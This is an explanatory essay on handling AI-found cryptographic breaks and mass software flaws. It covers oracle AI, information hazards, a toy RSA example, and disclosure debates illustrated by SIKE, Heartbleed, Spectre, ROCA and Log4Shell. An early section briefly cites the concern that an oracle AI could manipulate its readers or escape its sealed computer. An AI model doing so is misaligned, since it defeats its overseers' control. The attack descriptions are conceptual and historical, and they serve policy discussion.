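# Cryptographic breaks and mass software vulnerabilities found by AI: how to handle answers that undermine digital security

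## What it would mean for an AI system's answer to break digital security

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data private and to show who sent it. Email, online banking, software updates and most other internet traffic depend on a fairly small number of cryptographic algorithms and on the programs that implement them. This protection can fail if someone finds a fast way to break an algorithm or an error in a program. AI systems now look for both. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the company said it would be prudent to consider how researchers should respond if a model found one that did.

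In an extreme case, an AI system might answer someone's question with a fast method for breaking the cryptography the internet relies on, or with a list of several thousand unknown flaws in common software. Someone would then have to decide what to do with the answer.

### Oracles and information hazards

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range aims on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, notes that a pocket calculator is already a very narrow oracle. Bostrom also imagined a mathematics oracle that would accept only formally stated questions and instantly solve almost any problem that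 the world's mathematicians could solve by working together for a century. If a fast way to factor large numbers exists, such a machine might well return it.

Much of this literature is about how to control an oracle so that it can't manipulate the people who read its answers or escape the sealed computer that holds it. Part of the dispute is whether a machine can answer hard questions without having goals of its own. An answer that breaks cryptography is dangerous however that dispute is resolved. Even if the system is truthful, obedient and cut off from every network, the damage follows once a person acts on the answer or passes it on. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* briefly notes that an oracle's answers might in themselves be dangerous.

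Current AI systems are not oracles in the strict sense. Anthropic's model ran computations and consulted published papers inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But it produced a written attack, and the choices about what to do with one are the same whether or not the model ran experiments to find it.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides the standard term for the danger in the answer itself. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. False information falls outside the definition, so a mistaken claim to have broken a cipher is a different problem. A working attack is already a hazard while it is still secret, because it might spread.

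Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and several of his types bear on cryptography:

- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen. Working attack code belongs here.
- An idea hazard needs no detail. A general hint may be all that a capable person requires, and sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing can be done makes others more likely to do it.
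- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable.
- A knowing-too-much hazard falls on the holder, whom the knowledge may turn into a target.

He offers this as a catalogue and says he does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits. Calling a factoring method an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

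### Four building blocks

Engineers build secure systems from basic algorithms called cryptographic primitives. A browser mainly uses four kinds when it opens a web page.

Key agreement lets two computers that share no secret agree on a secret number by exchanging messages in the open. An eavesdropper can record every message but, as far as anyone knows, has no feasible way to work out the number.

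A digital signature shows who sent something. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. She uses the private key to compute a short string that depends on the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the message, and nobody without the private key should be able to produce a string that passes. Browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached the real website, and phones use them to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. Key agreement and signatures are most of what people mean by public-key cryptography.

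A symmetric cipher scrambles data for two parties who already hold the same key. The most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. Its 128-bit version applies a scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Symmetric ciphers are fast, so a browser typically uses key agreement to obtain a key and then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher.

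A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, without using a key. In a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. Signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so a failure of the hash function can also let an attacker forge signatures.

### RSA with two small primes

RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is a public-key method that can both encrypt and sign. An example with numbers small enough to check by hand shows what its security depends on.

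The owner picks two primes, p = 5 and q = 11, and multiplies them to get n = 55. She also computes (p − 1) × (q − 1) = 4 × 10 = 40. She chooses e = 3 as her public exponent and finds a number d such that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 40. Here d = 27 works, since 3 × 27 = 81 and 81 = 2 × 40 + 1. She publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27, the two primes and the number 40 secret.

To send her the number 7, someone cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55. Since 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13, he sends 13.

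To decrypt, the owner raises 13 to the 27th power and again keeps the remainder. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, she can do this by cubing three times (a convenience of such small numbers):

- 13³ = 2,197, which leaves 52
- 52³ = 140,608, which leaves 28
- 28³ = 21,952, which leaves 7

The two steps together raise 7 to the power 81, which recovers the message because 81 is one more than a multiple of 40. Raising a number to any such power leaves its remainder on division by 55 unchanged.

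An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 13. If he can factor 55 into 5 × 11, he can compute 40 and then the owner's private key, 27, the same way she did. He can then read whatever anyone sends her, including messages he recorded earlier. He can also forge her signature on anything he likes, because signing uses the same key. To sign the number 7, she raises it to the 27th power modulo 55, which gives 28, and anyone can check the signature by cubing 28 modulo 55 to get 7.

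The number 55 is easy to factor, but the public number in a real RSA key is commonly 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. No publicly known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size on existing computers. Nobody has proved that the problem must take too long to solve, so cryptographers call this belief a hardness assumption.

### What a patch can mend

For repair, the most important distinction in Anthropic's account of its results is between flawed implementations of sound algorithms and attacks on the algorithms. The model had earlier found programmers' mistakes in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that many programs rely on for encryption. The attacks of July 2026 were on the algorithms themselves.

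A patch can fix a flaw in one program. Suppose a programmer writes RSA software that draws its primes from a short list. An attacker can break the keys by trying each prime on the list, but the flaw doesn't weaken RSA itself. The programmer corrects the code, and users install the update and generate new keys. This may still be a lot of work, since thousands of products can use the same popular library, but it is clear what needs to be done.

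A flaw in the mathematics is worse because correct programs fail too. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, every correct implementation of RSA would be insecure, and no patch that kept RSA would help. Users would have to move to another algorithm, with new keys, and both ends of each connection would have to support it. Switching would not protect traffic that an eavesdropper had already stored. If an attack only weakens an algorithm, larger keys can sometimes restore its security, but the algorithm may then no longer be worth using. HAWK, one of the two algorithms that Anthropic's model attacked, is a signature scheme that NIST is reviewing as a possible defence against quantum computers. It would need keys twice the size to regain its claimed strength, which according to Anthropic removes many of the reasons for using it.

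An AI system could also return a general method for finding software flaws instead of a list of flaws. Defenders could eventually patch every flaw on a list, even one with five thousand entries, but no patch would stop attackers from running the method again on the next version of a program or on software that nobody has examined yet. Defenders can run the method too, so much depends on whether they can fix flaws as fast as it finds them. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the people who sort, verify and repair software bugs were already struggling to keep up with the number that language models discover.

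### Degrees of break

Cryptographers use the word "break" in several senses, and some breaks endanger no one. Researchers publish an attack that beats the best earlier one even if no one could ever run it.

Cryptographers usually measure the work an attack takes in powers of two, where each increase of one in the exponent doubles the work. An asymptotic attack outperforms earlier ones once keys are large enough, but this may make little difference in practice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best known attack on a key of n bits takes 2 to the power n/16 steps, and a new one takes n to the power 20. The new attack is a great theoretical advance, because the number of steps grows far more slowly as keys get longer. At 2,048 bits, however, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2²²⁰, so the new one is no help. It overtakes the old one just below 4,096 bits, where neither attack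 is feasible. Such a result would still alarm cryptographers, who would expect others to improve on it.

An attack can be practical at some key sizes and not at others. Anthropic's attack on HAWK reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the smallest keys from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, which real computers can perform. The number of steps still grows exponentially with key size, so recovering the larger keys remains impractical.

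Other attacks work only on a weakened version of an algorithm. Researchers study ciphers with some of their rounds removed to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Anthropic's AES result is one example. It covers seven of the ten rounds and builds on an attack that requires the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs chosen by the attacker. That is about 4 followed by 31 zeros, too many for anyone to run the attack even against the weakened cipher.

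A practical break is an attack that someone could run against the key sizes in use with resources they could obtain. For example, researchers broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant algorithms, in an hour on a laptop. An attack that needed a year in a national data centre would also be a practical break, though far fewer people could use it.

### What is different when a machine gives the answer

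People have found serious cryptographic flaws before, and institutions have some experience handling them. An answer from an AI system differs from these earlier discoveries in four ways, each a matter of degree.

An AI system may find a break before human research has led anyone to expect one. Human cryptanalysis often gives warning, as researchers break five rounds of a cipher, then six, then seven, and cautious users start to move away from it. HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review over two years when the model improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours of work. But the evidence that AI breaks come with less warning is weaker than this suggests. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, and the AES attack extends a long line of human papers. Sudden breaks also happen without AI, as when SIKE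 was broken.

The answer may also be hard to check. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested asking an untrustworthy oracle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Factoring is a good example, since one multiplication confirms the result. Theoretical attacks are much harder to verify. Anthropic's model took a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it. This suggests that the most dangerous answers will often be the quickest to confirm, while those that stay in doubt for longer will mostly be attacks that nobody can run yet. An exception would be a method that looked correct but needed a very large computer to test.

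The person who asks may not have had security in mind either. The symmetry used to break HAWK is a property of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a mathematician might ask about it out of curiosity. She could end up with an attack, no plan for handling it, and no idea whom to tell. Bostrom, discussing a version of this problem, wrote that the rules about which questions people ask, and how they report and spread the answers, could matter greatly. He also raised the possibility of an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts a catastrophe.

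Finally, anyone with a similar system may be able to obtain the same answer. Anthropic put the cost of each of its two results at roughly $100,000 in fees for running the model, and the person who supervised the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. A rumour that an attack exists could make it easier to repeat. In the AES work, the model initially reported that there was nothing to find, and it succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking. Someone who has heard the rumour has good reason to insist in the same way. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard.

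### Four views of what to do

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what the holder of such an answer should do with it. There are four main positions:

- Publish the answer at once and in full, so that everyone who depends on the broken system learns of it at the same time and no one can exploit it in private.
- Tell those who can repair the damage first, in confidence, and publish once they have a repair or a deadline has passed.
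- Warn the public to replace the broken algorithm, and hold back the method until most users have moved.
- Keep the answer secret, on the ground that any release would arm attackers sooner than it protected anyone else.

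## The case for publishing at once

People who hold the first view would release the answer in full as soon as they had reason to believe it. This view predates AI and comes from cryptologists, who publish attacks on each other's designs, and from programmers who began posting software flaws to public mailing lists in the 1990s.

### Where the view comes from

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Cryptologists still follow this principle. They publish their algorithms and invite others to attack them, because users have little reason to trust a design that only its inventor has examined.

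The custom of publishing cryptographic designs depends on the custom of publishing breaks. People trust RSA largely because no one has announced a fast factoring method despite decades of effort. This is evidence that RSA is secure only if people who find attacks normally announce them. Cryptologists therefore tend to post attacks before peer review, often on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a public preprint website, and often with working code.

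Researchers began publishing software flaws at once out of frustration with vendors, the companies that made the software. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) recounted in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that researchers used to report flaws quietly to the vendor or, after 1988, to CERT, a clearinghouse that checked each report and alerted the vendor. CERT published nothing until a fix was ready, so vendors faced no embarrassment for doing nothing, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened people who had found flaws. Researchers responded by posting the details to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice that became known as full disclosure. In its strict form, described in Computerwoche's *The full disclosure debate*, the finder publishes everything as soon as possible, even if the vendor doesn't know and no defence exists.

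By November 2001, people had been arguing for almost a decade over whether to publish software flaws at once, according to *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* (Jericho, 2001). Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, had just called immediate publication "information anarchy". He pointed to Code Red, Nimda and three other malicious programs that exploited flaws researchers had already demonstrated. Redmond Channel Partner's *Those Pesky Whistle Blowers* (2002) gives the usual answer, that vendors had no incentive to fix flaws until researchers published them.

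### The argument

Schneier describes a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone finds the flaw, rises again as more people learn of it, and jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled people can use. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many people don't install it. Schneier calls the area under the curve the window of exposure. Both sides want to shrink it but disagree about how.

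The disagreement is over whether publication speeds up the repair enough to outweigh the extra harm it causes, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a flaw does one unit of harm a day while only a few criminals know of it, and ten units a day once everyone does. A vendor under no pressure takes 600 days to repair it, so secrecy leads to 600 units of harm. If publication pushes the vendor to repair it within 30 days, the total is 300, and publishing is the better choice. If the repair takes 600 days however hard the vendor works, publishing raises the total to 6,000.

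Supporters of full disclosure expect the first outcome for several reasons. One is that vendors respond to public pressure. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues from economics that a flaw mostly harms users, so the vendor treats it as a public-relations problem, which publication makes worse.

Publishing at once also lets users protect themselves. An administrator who knows of a flaw can switch off the affected program or buy a different one. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson withheld a break of HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video, because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. Schneier points out that a prospective buyer could only choose whether to believe Ferguson or Intel.

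Publication also lets outsiders check the claim. Vague warnings are easy to deny, and false ones waste people's time. Schneier wants researchers to publish demonstration code as well as a description, partly because the code can also be used to test the vendor's patch.

Finally, full disclosure tells everyone about the flaw, not just a privileged group. If it is kept secret, the researchers, the vendor and perhaps some criminals know about it while everyone else makes decisions without the facts. Even a short private warning creates insiders, which Schneier says has problems of its own.

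The evidence that this worked is mostly testimony. Schneier wrote that in about eight years the industry had gone from belittling flaws to fixing them quickly, but he offered no measurements. Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, disagreed. *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (smcalearney, 2007), a magazine's notice on Bugtraq, summarises his view that disclosure was a marketing ploy that had fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits".

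Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) makes the narrower objection that the threat of disclosure gets vendors to act, so the finder may not have to carry it out. Schneier largely accepted this in 2007, calling a private head start for the vendor a good idea, but only as long as the threat of full disclosure remained.

He had never held the strict view. In 2001 he favoured giving vendors a few weeks' notice and condemned the distribution of easy-to-use attack tools. He also thought it wrong to publish flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would do serious harm. A fast factoring method would seem to fall under that exception.

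### SIKE, 2022

The SIKE attack is a good example of open publication working well. SIKE was a key agreement method built on the SIDH protocol, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's standards competition on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, conference talk). On 30 July, Castryck and Decru posted a preprint showing how to break it.

In SIDH, each side takes a secret path through a huge network of elliptic curves (curves whose points can be added together) and publishes the curve where the path ends. It also publishes where the path sends certain fixed points, because the other side needs this information to finish the computation. The attack exploits this extra information.

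The attacker guesses a short stretch of the secret path and uses the points to glue two curves into a single two-dimensional object. He then follows that object through a long chain of steps. A theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that the object will split back into two curves at the last step if the guess was right. Wrong guesses almost never produce a split. He can therefore confirm the key a small piece at a time instead of having to guess it all at once, which would be hopeless.

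Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reported these times for the versions of SIKE submitted to NIST, each on a single processor core:

| Version | NIST security level it aimed at | Time to recover a key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 (lowest) | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 (highest) | 20 hours 37 minutes |

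They later cut the first of these to about ten minutes.

Confirmation came almost immediately. On the day the paper appeared, a user called Doge Protocol (2022) posted a link to it in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on NIST's public mailing list. Jao replied 14 minutes later that the result was legitimate and "very impressive". He mentioned a possible repair, starting from a less predictable curve, and warned that attacks only get better. On 10 August another cryptographer told the list about a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too.

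Outsiders could use the attack just as quickly. By 1 August, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland was preparing to show an audience that Castryck and Decru's code solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes (*Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, 2022). A week later, Giacomo Pope's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (2022) described a version rewritten for SageMath, a free mathematics program.

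Publication stopped SIKE before it could become a standard, and it did very little harm because SIKE had hardly any users outside trials. NIST had already chosen another key-establishment method, and three more candidates remained in the fourth round, so the only fix needed was not to adopt SIKE. The designers may have had some warning, since one of them, Craig Costello, is thanked in the preprint for questions and suggestions.

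### Chen's claim, 2024

In the second case, open publication dealt with a mistake. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have found a fast quantum algorithm for a problem called learning with errors. The problem is to recover secret numbers from a list of linear equations. Each equation gives only the remainder after division by a fixed number, with a small random error added. Ordinary algebra would recover the secret numbers if there were no errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them, even on a quantum computer. Close relatives of this problem underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for key establishment and signatures that are meant to resist quantum attack.

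Chen said his algorithm did not break the systems NIST had selected. It worked only if q was large compared with the errors and the number of unknowns. Even with very small errors, q had to be at least roughly the square of the number of unknowns. One common version of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, has 768 unknowns, so q would have to be at least about 590,000, but Kyber's q is 3,329.

The claim alarmed cryptologists anyway, because someone might close the gap. Scott Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that a correct result would leave the main lattice systems precarious, with few good replacements. He had asked the leading experts, and a week after the paper appeared none would say whether it was correct. The algorithm had nine steps and used unfamiliar tools. Aaronson invited comments on his blog from anyone studying it, and one commenter set up a chat server for lattice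 and quantum specialists, which gained 400 members in two days.

Other researchers worked out which schemes the algorithm would affect if it was correct. Nigel Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, concluded on 15 April that it would apply to BGV, a scheme for computing on encrypted data, but not to Kyber or Dilithium, the basis of ML-DSA. He revised his notes in public over the next two days. A colleague pointed out that real systems reveal far fewer equations than the algorithm seemed to need, and Chen helped Smart resolve two difficulties.

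On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step, which was supposed to extract an equation for the secret numbers. The step assumed that a quantum state repeated at a regular interval, but it did not. Chen announced the same day that he didn't know how to fix the bug and that his claim no longer held. *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) reproduced his note. *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Shmueli, 2024) had raised another objection two days before the error was found, but Shmueli withdrew it on 19 April.

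Two people caught the error in eight days, which is fast for a paper that experts found so hard to read. A small group working in confidence might not have included either of them, and might have begun moving users away from secure systems because of a false alarm. But publication would have carried little risk here even if the algorithm had been right, since nobody had a quantum computer that could run it.

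### A break in something billions use

Neither case involved a correct attack that needed little computing power and targeted a widely used system. If an AI system produced a way to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number overnight on an ordinary computer, the strength of each argument for publishing would change.

Pressure on vendors would do less good against a break in RSA than it did in the 1990s, when a vendor could often repair a flaw quickly once it wanted to. No amount of pressure could get RSA replaced everywhere in a month. In the invented example above, this is the case where publishing raises the harm from 600 units to 6,000. Publishing would still hurry along organisations that had been putting off the change.

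Users would have fewer ways to protect themselves. Those who learned of the break could stop sending sensitive messages, or choose services that had already moved to other algorithms. But they couldn't change how their bank's website proves its identity, or protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

Public checking would also matter less. As the cryptographer Matthew Green noted on his blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2026, anyone with the code can check an attack that runs in a few hours, so a few people could confirm an overnight factoring method on newly generated RSA keys. Open review helps most with claims like Chen's, where publication gives attackers nothing they can use in the meantime.

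The delay between a paper and a usable tool is also shrinking. Schneier could distinguish a research paper from an easy-to-use attack program because it took skill to turn one into the other. Anthropic's model itself built and tested its attack on the HAWK signature scheme. A similar model could probably turn a clear description of a factoring method into a program for someone who didn't understand the method.

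The objection to a privileged group, however, becomes stronger, because governments would want such a method and each person who learned of it could leak it or use it. Outsiders could not tell whether the holders were using the time to organise repairs or to spy.

Supporters of publication also reply that secrecy would not protect those billions of users for long. Other people may already know of the flaw or may soon find it. Just before they posted the SIKE attack, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas, and by 10 August Maino and Martindale had released their own paper. When an AI system finds the flaw, a rival may only need to ask a similar model the same question.

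If that is right, secrecy gives users a head start of unknown length. Even a few months could help a great deal if people used them to replace the broken algorithm, but hardly at all if the holder told no one who could start that work.

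## The case for telling the repairers first

People who hold the second view would use that head start for repairs and publish afterwards. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and it is the usual way of handling software flaws.

### From report to publication

The clearinghouse that frustrated researchers in the 1990s still does this work, now under the name CERT/CC. Its guidance, CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapts an international standard. In outline, a case runs as follows:

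1. Report. The finder privately sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, often with a program that demonstrates it. If the vendor doesn't answer, or many vendors share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Confirmation. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is compared with the others on its list.
3. Embargo. Everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it confidential until a set date.
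4. Repair. The vendor writes and tests a patch, or finds a workaround such as switching off the affected feature.
5. Publication. The vendor releases the patch with a notice, and the finder publishes the details then or some weeks later. Users still have to install the patch.

Coordinators disagree about whom to tell during the embargo. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can help with the solution. That can include vendors whose own products are safe and operators of critical infrastructure it believes are at risk. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, by default tells only the vendor or project that must write the fix. Project Zero (2019) reports that wider sharing led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to tell.

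A narrow embargo can leave users exposed for longer when one company's product contains another's. If a chip maker repairs its driver software, phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker builds the repair into an update. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would fall, without giving any technical details.

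### Why there is a deadline

The finder of a flaw conventionally publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these terms in an update on Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in critical software. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a standard.

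The deadline exists because vendors put off repairs that nobody is waiting for. Project Zero's researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Once the team set deadlines, vendors almost always met them. By July 2025, it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group. The team also accepts that some vendors fixed its bugs ahead of others that had no deadline, so the figures may overstate the benefit to users.

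Project Zero argues that publishing the remaining 95 made little difference to attackers, because a typical report describes only one flaw in the chain that an attacker needs. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could usually have found a substitute for that flaw.

AI has weakened the assumptions behind a 90-day wait. Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to write a patch. If they met that deadline, it withheld the details for 30 days after the patch's release so that users could install it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of the extra 30 days, arguing that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. It will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

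The change is gradual because vendors objected to a sudden one. They said it would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs, and would lead companies to fix minor bugs that had a deadline before serious bugs that didn't. A vendor that could not meet the deadline might also stop trying.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, vendors will have 30 days before disclosure for serious flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and 45 days for other flaws. The company will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that under Project Zero's new terms, software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

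### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is a free cryptographic library that a large share of web servers used in 2014 to encrypt their connections. To check that a connection was still alive, a browser could send a short text and state its length, and the server would send the text back. From March 2012, OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send three letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the three letters followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

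Neel Mehta of Google's security team had found the flaw by 21 March 2014, and Google began repairing its own servers. It told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. According to a timeline by Ben Grubb in the *Sydney Morning Herald*, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other websites, had a fix in place by 31 March. Akamai, a similar company, had one by 4 April. Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business learned of the flaw when the public did.

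Meanwhile engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the same flaw independently at the start of April. It had gone unreported for two years before the two groups reported it within a week of each other. Codenomicon told Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL had planned to release the patch on 9 April, but its team judged that two finds so close together made waiting more dangerous, and released it on 7 April instead.

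In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable. The figure fell to about 11% two days after the bug was disclosed, and to about 3% after two months. They found no sign of attacks before the disclosure, and the first attempts came less than a day after it.

The patch stopped further leaks but didn't protect sites whose private keys had already been copied. Owners also needed new keys, but only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month. Of those, 14% kept the old private key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen.

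### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched stays briefly in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can infer what that data was by timing how quickly the processor fetches various items. Two flaws of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, together affected most computers and phones in use. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's private memory, while Spectre let attackers trick other programs into leaking their own secrets.

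Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Later that year researchers at Graz University of Technology and at the German company Cyberus Technology also found Meltdown, and a group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. In July 2017 Anders Fogh published a blog post about his unsuccessful attempt to read protected memory in this way, which may have shown some of them where to look.

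Project Zero's usual deadline would have fallen at the end of August. Project Zero extended it because the repair needed coordinated changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, and the companies agreed on a new date of 9 January 2018. They brought in the large software and cloud firms but left out many smaller ones. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US cyber-security officials before the news became public. CERT/CC, which also had no warning, at first advised people to replace their processors.

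The embargo ended six days early. Linux, the free operating system that runs most cloud servers, is developed in public, so its programmers could not make the Meltdown repair in secret. Outsiders noticed a large, hurried and poorly explained change to the way Linux protects its memory. On 2 January *The Register* reported that Intel processors had a serious design flaw. The finders published the next day, 216 days after Horn's report.

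Patches for Meltdown were mostly ready. Spectre was harder to repair, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made computers restart unexpectedly. Researchers kept finding variants of Spectre for years.

### ROCA, 2017

ROCA is the closest of these cases to a break of RSA. The German chip maker Infineon supplied a library that generated RSA keys inside identity cards, security tokens and laptop chips. To save time, the library built its primes to a formula. Each prime p had the form

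p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of the first several small primes, and only k and a vary from key to key. For a 2,048-bit key, M is itself about 970 bits long. That leaves roughly 300 bits of free choice in a prime of 1,024 bits.

Matúš Nemec and colleagues found the pattern and showed how to exploit it in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). The attacker guesses part of the information about one of the key's prime factors, then runs each guess through a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which can recover the whole factor if the guess is right. The team estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about three months on one processor core and cost less than $100. A 2,048-bit key would take about 140 years on one core, but an attacker could divide that work among many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000.

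The team told Infineon about the flaw at the start of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before announcing it. By the time of the announcement on 16 October, Microsoft, Google and several laptop makers had released updates. Estonia, where citizens use their identity cards to sign contracts and vote online, had less time. The researchers told its authorities on 30 August. On 5 September the government announced that about 750,000 cards had a security risk, without describing the attack. It blocked the affected cards' certificates on the night of 3 November. Owners could renew them online or at an office, because the chips already supported elliptic-curve cryptography, another public-key method that the flaw did not affect.

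The announcement of 16 October left out the attack, which the team planned to present at a conference two weeks later. But it came with a tool for detecting weak keys, and the tool exposed the pattern in the primes. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, two cryptographers outside the team, rebuilt the attack from these clues before the paper appeared. In *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), they present this as a test of how little a partial disclosure conceals.

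### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to record events. If the recorded text contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j would contact a server named in the text and could run code that the server sent back. Typing such an instruction into a login form or chat box could therefore be enough to take over a computer.

Chen Zhaojun of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the software. Within a week, the volunteers began work on a fix in a public code repository. On 8 December, Chen warned them that people were discussing the details on a Chinese messaging service. A working demonstration of the flaw appeared online on 9 December, and Apache released its fix the next day. In its records from 1 December, Cloudflare later found attempts to exploit the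 flaw.

The first patch was incomplete, and Apache issued two more within ten days. Installing the patches was harder than writing them, because Log4j sat inside thousands of other products and many organisations had no list of those products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated in 2022 and found that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It had not learned of any significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it noted that nobody could collect complete data. The Board also examined a Chinese rule that requires companies to report flaws promptly to the government.

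### When an embargo helps

| Case | From report to publication | Told early | How the secrecy ended | Fix at publication | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 6 days | OpenSSL, Cloudflare, Akamai and a few others | A second finder came forward | Yes | About 3% of popular secure sites still vulnerable after two months |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 216 days | Chip makers, large software and cloud companies | Outsiders read the Linux changes | Mostly for Meltdown, partly for Spectre | Faulty updates and years of new variants |
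| ROCA | About 8 months | Infineon and large customers; Estonia in the seventh month | The finders published as planned | Yes for many devices | Estonia blocked the affected certificates 18 days later |
| Log4Shell | 15 days | Apache's volunteers | Details leaked and a demonstration appeared | One day later, incomplete | Expected to take a decade or more |

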